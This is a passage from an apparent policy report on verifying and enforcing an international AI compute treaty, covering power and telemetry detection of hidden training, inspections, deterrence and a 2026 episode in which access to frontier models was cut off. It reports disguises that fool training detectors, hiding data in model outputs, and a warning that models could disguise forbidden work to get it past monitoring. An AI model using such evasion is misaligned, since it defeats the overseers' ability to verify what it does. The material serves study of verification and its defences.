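The tap is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret training out of the building, not to stop the training itself. Even with the tap in place, an operator could hide information in the small random variations of a model's answers, at about 0.1 bits for each token (a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator running 200,000 chips at full capacity could get a one-terabyte model out this way in under three days. The remedy is to make models' answers exactly repeatable, so that any variation is suspicious, and DeepSeek has released software that does much of this. Nobody has yet built the tap. A software simulation of it handled 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link can carry 100,000.

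### Power meters and repeated work

The third layer measures physical signals, mainly electricity use, to estimate how much work the chips did. Inspectors also do spot checks, repeating part of a declared job to verify that the work was real. If the estimate exceeds the declared total, the chips also did undeclared work.

Most of the testing in 2026 was of ways to check how chips are used. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that the chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature. Their software told training from other work 97.6% of the time when nobody was trying to fool it. The most effective disguise they tried cut detection to 42.6%. A dishonest operator could more simply fake the readings, because the operator's own software reports them.

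In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping an external probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The main sign of training is a quieter signal when the chip updates the model's weights, which it doesn't do when only running a model.

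They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a detector trained on the others but not on that one. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise was to train a small add-on to the model and hide the updates among ordinary question-answering. The detector caught this 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule for the brief dip in power that each update causes. They wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, an advantage that real inspectors might not have.

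Putting a probe on every chip would be a huge job, so metering a whole building would be more practical. During a training run, thousands of chips compute hard, pause to share their results and start again about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time.

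Only one of the eight disguises tested worked, and it involved wildly varying the amount of work in each cycle. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. The irregular training also needed 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. However, these results all come from simulated power data, and a data centre doing some other rhythmic job would also set off the alarm.

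A meter of this kind detects training but does not measure the size of the run. Because the MIRI draft allows small runs, inspectors also need accounts of chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 7.3 million chip-hours in a month, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 700,000 of them, on the assumptions used above. If inspectors could not account for 10% of the site's chip-hours, the site could complete one banned run every month.

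Baker and colleagues admit that off-chip methods are imprecise, and they designed their layers for larger activities, in which thousands of chips run for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the MIRI ceiling. The ceiling may therefore be too low to enforce with these layers.

### Employees and spies

The fourth layer is whistleblowing, which can expose misuse of chips as well as banned research. Baker and colleagues would let employees confidentially read some of what their employer has told inspectors, so they could spot a lie. Staff would also meet inspectors in person regularly, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. Data-centre technicians and chip designers would be as useful as AI researchers. One expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design usually leaves a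 paper trail and needs several levels of approval, so many people would know about a secret alteration.

Interviews, the fifth layer, can catch people who don't want to report anything, because people who lie as a group have to keep their accounts consistent. But a state can coach interviewees, and it can choose loyal people in the first place.

The sixth layer is national intelligence, which includes human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. It works without the other side's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Smaller countries would mostly have to rely on other countries' intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could trust the United States and China to catch each other cheating, since each has a strong interest in doing so. But an agency may be unable to share its proof without exposing its source.

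Governments could start using all three of these layers quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, carefully chosen team.

### What the layers can do together

Each technical layer has gaps that another can fill. A power meter can reveal undeclared work but not what it was. Repeating a declared job can show that the declaration was false, but it can't detect jobs the operator never declared. Someone who breaks the security inside a chip escapes the first layer but still needs electricity and probably accomplices, so the third and fourth layers might still detect them.

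The six layers are less independent than they appear. A government that controls its citizens closely can weaken whistleblowing, interviews and foreign intelligence at the same time. Linked small sites avoid taps and meters, which aren't installed below the 16-chip limit, so a treaty depends on chip tracking and people willing to disclose them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered the hardest opponent, a well-resourced state determined to cheat. They found that most technical methods needed years of development. They expected power readings to be poor at identifying work that such a state wanted to hide, and called the trusted computers needed to rerun jobs "a tall order". The 2026 experiments produced more encouraging results for power readings, but a few researchers without a government's budget devised the disguises.

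Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Training normally sends far more data between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow only enough data in or out of the group for text. The methods for linking distant sites weaken this idea because they are designed to send very little data, so the limit would have to be severe. For sites of 16 chips, Rahman estimates that reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs $31 million with connections of 100 megabits a second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits.

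The main proposal for coping with immature verification technology is to give inspectors physical access. An inspector in the building can see that a cable is unplugged without trusting any software. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues takes this approach and would at first keep inspectors at declared sites continuously. If the inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. American nuclear regulators already station two inspectors at each commercial plant. A treaty could start this way without waiting for better chips, as long as both governments accepted the intrusion and the cost of idle hardware.

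Even a permanent inspector would struggle to tell whether chips were being used only for permitted work. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check that an existing one is not helping to design a better one. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not capable enough for this to matter. Models have become much more capable since then, so inspectors may need to examine what models are asked to do as well as how they were trained. Scher warns that users, or the models themselves, could disguise forbidden work as permitted work to get it past monitoring software.

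### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Inspection would expose much of what makes an AI company valuable, including its model weights, training methods and data, along with its customers' private information. In a government data centre it could expose military secrets. An inspector from a rival country could learn a useful training method without copying anything.

The MIRI draft offers only modest protection for developers' secrets. When a developer submitted its code and data for a monitored run, the treaty's technical body would see them under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors could not remove storage devices. But the body could demand copies of the model during and after training, and it would share information about the run with both governments.

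The instruments can also leak information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used power or electromagnetic signals to work out a model's design, and even its weights. A building's meter that takes two readings a second should reveal far less than their own probe, which takes ten million, and this is another reason to prefer the meter.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways for inspectors to test a model without seeing it. One uses Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties combine encrypted data in a program both have approved. The developer supplies the model, the inspectors supply the tests, and the program releases only the agreed output, perhaps just a pass or a fail. The British AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The method depends on the chip's security, which a hostile state might break.

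The other is a small "trusted cluster" that each side guards against the other. The inspectors supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so they know the results are genuine. The inspected country controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. This relies more on walls and guards than on perfect chips, so it is probably the better choice for rival states at first. However, the inspectors may not trust the other country's chips. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software can cost about 10,000 times as much as using a real one. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on the inspectors' own chips instead.

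A country would also worry that foreign devices in its data centres could be used to spy on it or to shut the centres down. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, published designs and that random samples be taken apart for examination.

For the most sensitive sites, the MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners. The United States and China would probably insist on this, but a military data centre is also where a state would be most likely to hide a banned project. Each government would have to decide how much secrecy it could accept from the other.

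### Watching non-parties from outside

If a country refused to join a treaty, other governments could not use any instruments inside its data centres. They would have to piece together evidence from satellites, electricity data, trade records and spies.

Satellites are the easiest to use because they need nobody's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs large cooling towers but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but a hostile government can keep them out of its airspace.

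Electricity records would help, but outsiders normally need the power company's cooperation to get them. Even then, a large steady load does not prove that a site is used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts each, and that many factories also run day and night. Trade records can narrow the search. Sellers will have records of a country's purchases of AI chips, or of specialised cooling equipment and transformers, unless it bought them through front companies, as chip smugglers often do.

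This evidence can suggest where the chips are and how many a site could hold, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about what the chips are doing. They could calculate only the most computation a site might have done, which is little reassurance when 10,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in one to three days, depending on the number format and how well the developer used the chips. A government would need to discover such a site during construction, because the developer could easily have trained its first banned model by the time a satellite photographed the finished building.

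Only intelligence agencies could hope to learn whether a country outside the treaty was training a model or running one, and they would have to recruit an insider or break into the country's networks. Treaty members would therefore often have to decide how to respond based on a suspicious building, some missing chips and a secret source.

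## Responding to violators and holdouts

The government behind a suspicious building might be a treaty member that is cheating, a member that has openly stopped obeying, or a country that never joined. What other governments may lawfully do depends on what that government agreed to.

A member that secretly trains a banned model has broken a promise, and it has already consented to inspections. The other members can use the treaty's procedures to respond, but their main problem is proving the violation.

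A breach is easy to prove when a member openly defies the rules, but that member can also expel the inspectors. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, lets the other members respond to a serious breach by suspending the treaty entirely or only towards the offender. Suspension suits a trade agreement better than an AI ceiling, because it would release the offender from the limit it wanted to escape. Cutting off the offender's access to chips and other benefits makes more sense. International law also lets the injured countries retaliate in ways that would normally be illegal, as long as their response is proportionate and doesn't involve force.

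Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them, so India, Israel and Pakistan did not violate the NPT by building nuclear weapons. If Brazil stayed out of an AI treaty and trained a model above the treaty's ceiling, members could refuse to sell it chips or to admit its researchers, because no country has a general duty to do either. World Trade Organization rules limit trade bans but make an exception for national security. But members could not demand an inspection or claim to be punishing a violation.

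### The ladder of responses

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a dispute between members starts with a question, which the suspected member must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. This step is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until it does, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the country that requested the inspection and the country being inspected must approve the inspectors. No member has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

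If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

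Non-parties would start at a higher level of escalation, since members would deny them chips and chipmaking machines from the beginning. In a separate commentary on non-parties, MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services, partly so that foreign companies cannot undercut members' companies that bear the cost of compliance. It also proposes restricting their supplies of raw materials for AI hardware. Researchers who moved to a non-party to do banned work would risk arrest.

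| Response | Against whom | Who decides | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Members | Any member | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Challenge inspection | Members | Executive Council, by consensus | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Extra monitoring or surrender of chips | Members | Executive Council | Remedies in the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Denial of chips and chipmaking machines | Non-parties | Automatic under the treaty | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
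| Trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans | Members and non-parties | Each government; the council can call for sanctions | UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea |
| Sabotage, seizure or attack | Members and non-parties | Any member, with council review afterwards | Cyber sabotage and bombing of Iran; bombing of Iraq |

The rules oddly require less agreement for an attack than for an inspection. The United States and China must both agree to order an inspection, but a single member with "credible evidence" could bomb a data centre. The council would review the attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

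The draft limits the use of force. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues admit that similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated, but they prefer to spell them out because a clear threat deters better and written rules can also define when force is not acceptable.

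*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 countries that decides by majority. The UN Security Council's five permanent members would have seats but no veto, so other countries could outvote the United States or China on whether an inspection should go ahead or an attack had been justified. That would be fairer to the other members, but it gives the two leading powers a reason to prefer the later draft.

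### Whether force would be legal

The draft bases its Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which is a weak legal basis for them. Article 2(4) forbids using or threatening force against another state. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that might develop later.

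Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and could do so too quickly for a country to wait before acting. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, saying that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. They expect norms to change once governments understand the danger. International law can change when states act on a new rule and others accept it, but it has not yet done so here.

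Members could try to solve the problem by consenting in advance, and under the draft they agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. This might help to justify action against a member, but not against a non-party, which would not have consented. Even against a member, an AI treaty cannot authorise what the UN Charter forbids, because under Article 103 a country's Charter duties override its duties under any other treaty.

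The Security Council offers a sounder legal route. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can declare a threat to peace, then impose sanctions or authorise force against any country, whether or not it has joined an AI treaty. The Council can also make general rules, as it did in 2004 when it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution could bind non-parties to parts of an AI treaty.

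The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a UN Security Council resolution, so the council could never act against any of them or, in practice, against a country that one of them chose to protect. Even if the United States and China founded the treaty, the other three would each have to support enforcement or abstain. Russia, for example, could protect a holdout simply to gain influence over it.

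Cyber sabotage is legally less clear than bombing. Governments have not agreed when it amounts to force, and they often deny responsibility for it.

### Deterrence without a treaty

None of these procedures would do much to restrain a founding member. Finke assumes that the great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an agreement, and that the main damage would be to their reputation. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose a harsher restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

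Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overcame even its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use those weapons, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have little reason to begin. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to make the project fail, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as in nuclear deterrence.

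The paper argues that rivalry will produce such threats anyway, and that governments should make them more stable. Governments could tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, respond in gradual steps, build data centres away from cities and add inspections. The paper rejects a purely voluntary moratorium on the grounds that states would break a treaty with no threat of force behind it.

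The non-proliferation part of the strategy mainly concerns terrorists and other rogue actors. Besides tracking chips, governments would protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against dangerous requests. Rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither gains if a terrorist group acquires an AI model that can help design a virus. But this part of the strategy gives Germany or Brazil no reason to renounce frontier AI.

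Critics have focused on deterrence. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger for sabotage should be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that automation increases gradually, so a developer could always take one more small step. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They add that a vague line can still deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

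Spies might also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials because its progress came partly from better algorithms, which satellites cannot see. A government could miss a real breakthrough or attack a data centre meant only to provide cloud services. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, even without their proposals. That is true, but a policy of striking early makes each false alarm more dangerous.

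Sabotage also probably wouldn't stop a determined state. MIRI notes that developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. In the war games its analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, and a state that ignores the threat loses about the same, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that deterrence may not prevent superintelligence. They think it would still make a rival spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods, and would allow some years to arrange inspections.

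The threat might not be believable. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Better security could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, the only threat left would be a missile strike. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement largely depends on security strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other. That range is narrow, and security would have to stay within it for years.

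Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that cost the United States at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

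$$0.7\times 0.6\times 0.6\approx 0.25$$

These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan can have a one-in-four chance of working even when each step looks more likely than not to succeed.

Other proposals would give up the threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance, along with measures to make each country more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, without trying to slow AI progress. Both approaches would lower the risk of war but would not stop a holdout.

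MIRI would keep deterrence but set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chip factories or the large concentrations of computing power that frontier AI requires. A treaty with a compute ceiling and a chip register sets roughly that threshold. An unregistered cluster of 10,000 chips is much easier to define, and to detect in photographs, than an intelligence recursion. The danger of escalation remains and is greatest between the United States and China, which have most of the chips. Treaty members could strike a small holdout at far less risk to themselves.

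### The race against breakout

Breakout time is the time a state needs, once it decides to break the rules, to build what they forbid. Enforcement can work only if

$$T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{respond}}<T_{\text{breakout}}$$

To match GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a three-month run, a country would need a data centre and about 21,000 H100s, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Finke cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a much larger, gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. The three-month run is an assumption, as is the month that the table allows for other governments to ask questions, agree on a response and carry it out.

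| Starting point | Breakout time | Time available for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already running in a data centre | 3 months | 2 months |
| Chips in storage, no data centre | 4 + 3 = 7 months | 6 months |
| No chips, but smugglers can supply them within a year while construction goes on | 12 + 3 = 15 months | 14 months |
| No chips and no suppliers anywhere | A decade or more | Years |

The last row uses Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long a country would need if existing chips and their supply chain no longer existed. That estimate would not apply while a major supplier such as China stayed outside the treaty.

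If a member with chips already running expelled its inspectors, other governments would know that day and have nearly three months to respond. A country outside the treaty would have no inspectors, so other governments might learn of its model only when someone used it.

Breakout time also determines which responses can work. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted lasting limits in July 2015, more than eight years later. Sanctions that take that long cannot stop a three-month training run, or even a seven-month breakout. If a country already had the chips, governments would have few options between a quick negotiation and an attack, but if it did not, they would have time for export controls, sanctions and patient diplomacy. The best argument for controlling chips is therefore that it makes force less necessary.

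The United States and China, which would keep their chips under the draft, would have the shortest breakout times. Scher and colleagues recognise the danger but want people to go on using existing AI, and they trust inspection and political will to prevent a breakout. They also mention stronger options. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. Either option would immediately lengthen breakout times without an air strike, but each government would be giving a rival the power to shut down its AI industry, possibly during an unrelated crisis.

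Nobody could prevent a breach of the treaty's own ceiling in this example, because the 21,000 chips would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after about 33 hours. The time the country would need to train a dangerous model matters more, but nobody knows how much compute that takes. Scher and colleagues therefore set the ceiling low enough that crossing it would probably not be a disaster in itself. That margin would shrink if research continued at its recent pace, because a year later the same chips could do the three-month run in one month.

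### What force achieved in Iraq and Iran

Scher and colleagues cite both countries as precedents for Protective Actions. Both belonged to the NPT, so they are precedents for acting against members suspected of cheating, not against holdouts.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then secretly expanded its nuclear work, using uranium enrichment methods that did not need the reactor. Inspectors discovered the full extent of this work only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. They dismantled the programme over the following years, with UN authority to destroy what they found, while Iraq was under heavy sanctions.

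Iraq repeatedly obstructed UN weapons inspectors, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. The UN had withdrawn the inspectors just before the attack, and they did not return until 2002. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, largely because they believed that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes, but they found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The bombing had helped to cut off the best source of evidence, which led to this mistake, and the invasion did far more harm than the 1998 strikes.

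The use of force against Iran's nuclear program began covertly around 2010, when a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Scher and colleagues say it destroyed many of them, but MIRI's critique of MAIM says it probably destroyed 11% of those it could have reached. Iran replaced the destroyed centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

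The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran achieved more. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. The American government estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

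In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later, bombing the underground plant at Fordow among other targets. According to a leaked early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. In September the Security Council's earlier sanctions came back into force.

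Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran. That action shows that a powerful state will attack another country's technology programme without Security Council authorisation, and can do so without immediately starting a wider war. But the attacks of 2025 delayed Iran's programme without ending it, and they left inspectors knowing less than before. China also condemned the American strikes as illegal, and an AI treaty that relied on this precedent would need China as a co-founder.

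A strike on an AI project might cause a longer delay than a strike on a nuclear programme, provided the chip embargo held. Iran could build its own centrifuges, but a country cut off from TSMC could not replace 21,000 destroyed chips. If it could still buy or smuggle chips, it might resume training within months. The strike would also have to come before the training run finished, because a government that had copied the finished weights elsewhere would still have the model after the data centre was bombed.

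## What restricted countries lose and what they are offered

Threats discourage a country from staying outside a treaty, but the country also weighs what it would give up and gain by joining. Its losses depend on the type of treaty and on whether it signs.

| Loss | Country outside the treaty | Junior member of a two-tier treaty | Ordinary member of a common-limit treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building frontier models | Free to try, but without new chips | Gives it up while the leaders continue | Gives it up along with the leaders |
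| Computing capacity | No new chips from members | Can buy chips, under monitoring | Can buy chips, under monitoring |
| Access to the best models | Members may cut it off | Depends on the leaders | Keeps existing models |
| Defence against AI-enabled attack | Weaker if access to models ends | Depends on the leaders | Keeps existing tools |
| Income | Loses sales of AI services to members | Pays the leaders' companies for AI | Loses the growth that better models would bring |
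| A say in the rules | None | Little | Little without a council seat |

Only the loss of chip supply falls on non-parties alone. Junior members share the others to some degree.

### Models, chips, income and influence

Few countries would lose a frontier AI industry, because few have one. Outside the United States and China, France's Mistral is among the most credible contenders. It was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $23.2 billion (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), about 42 times as much. A two-tier treaty would make it illegal for Mistral to catch up by training frontier models.

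Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that a gap of a few percentage points might not justify the cost of racing, and that Europe could focus on smaller, more efficient models. Most treaty designs would not restrict small models. If Wachter is right, a country mainly gives up the option to build frontier models later, when they may matter more or cost less.

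Even a country that never trains a large model needs chips, because its hospitals, banks and ministries need them to run the models they use. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Its wider technology plan aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade. Five American companies expected to spend more than that on capital projects in 2026 alone. European countries that joined a treaty could carry on building data centres, with inspectors in the larger ones, but those that stayed out would struggle to get chips to put in them. Their existing chips would keep working, but if the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a country that had 1% of it and could buy no more would have about 0.03% after five years.

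The loss of income is clearest in countries that sell services built on foreign models. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally*, and the Indian outsourcing company TCS had agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees. If India lost access, TCS could lose contracts to a competitor in a country that still had it. Junior members of a two-tier treaty would keep access, but they would buy their AI from companies in the leading countries, with no domestic frontier developer to hold prices down.

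Influence is harder to measure. Vashistha, in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), argues that the rest of the world already has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Britain has had more than most, because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release. But the institute depends on companies for access to the models, and a treaty that let Washington decide whether the institute gets access would weaken its position further.

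A country's cyber defences suffer when it loses access to AI models that find software flaws. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that average repair times fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread. An excluded country would still benefit when foreign companies repaired widely used programs. But nobody abroad would check its tax system or power grid software on its behalf, and attackers with a good model could search both for flaws.

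### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government could take frontier models away from other countries. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

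On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

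Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts also objected and asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund.

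OpenAI then limited its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it should not become normal. About 20 companies took part at first, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

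| Model | Who had to wait | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All customers worldwide | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | The first American organisations to regain access | 12 to 26 June | 14 days |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | June to September | About three months |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside the approved group | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |

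More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 before any foreign organisation did. ENISA had negotiated access just before the order. It did not receive the model until September, after Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The order applied to American allies too. The British government spent a weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) notes that the order came just as the EU was preparing to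 join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) that nobody had done anything wrong. But he said countries would be at fault if they ignored the lesson and failed to diversify. The Wire reported that India had gained access to an earlier version of Mythos only that month.

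The order probably did little practical damage. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but they had had it for only three days and could return to older Claude models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* points out that European governments had not yet built leading American models deeply into public services. The same order would do far more harm in a country that had spent five years building them in.

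The order may not have been aimed at foreigners. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available. That may explain why the order was so broad, but allies still lost access without anyone having decided that they were a threat.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By mid-July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

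Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's institute for testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a worrying precedent and noted that the institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. The United States therefore also loses some independent testing when models are withheld from the institute.

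In late September the White House asked American developers to stop sharing models with the British institute, arguing that the United States should check American systems first. It reversed the decision within weeks (Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). The new American framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would bar companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

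### What the leaders could offer

Chips are the most tangible thing leading countries can offer. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, countries with certified AI regulation could import chips. The international agency would also promote peaceful uses of AI, for example by training people, helping countries build computing infrastructure and running joint projects for the public good.

Belfield also describes two French proposals, a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. If the whole fund were spent on H100s at $30,000 each, it would buy about 19,000, or 0.1% of the world's AI chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. These chips would help researchers in a small country, but they would hardly compensate a large one for giving up frontier AI.

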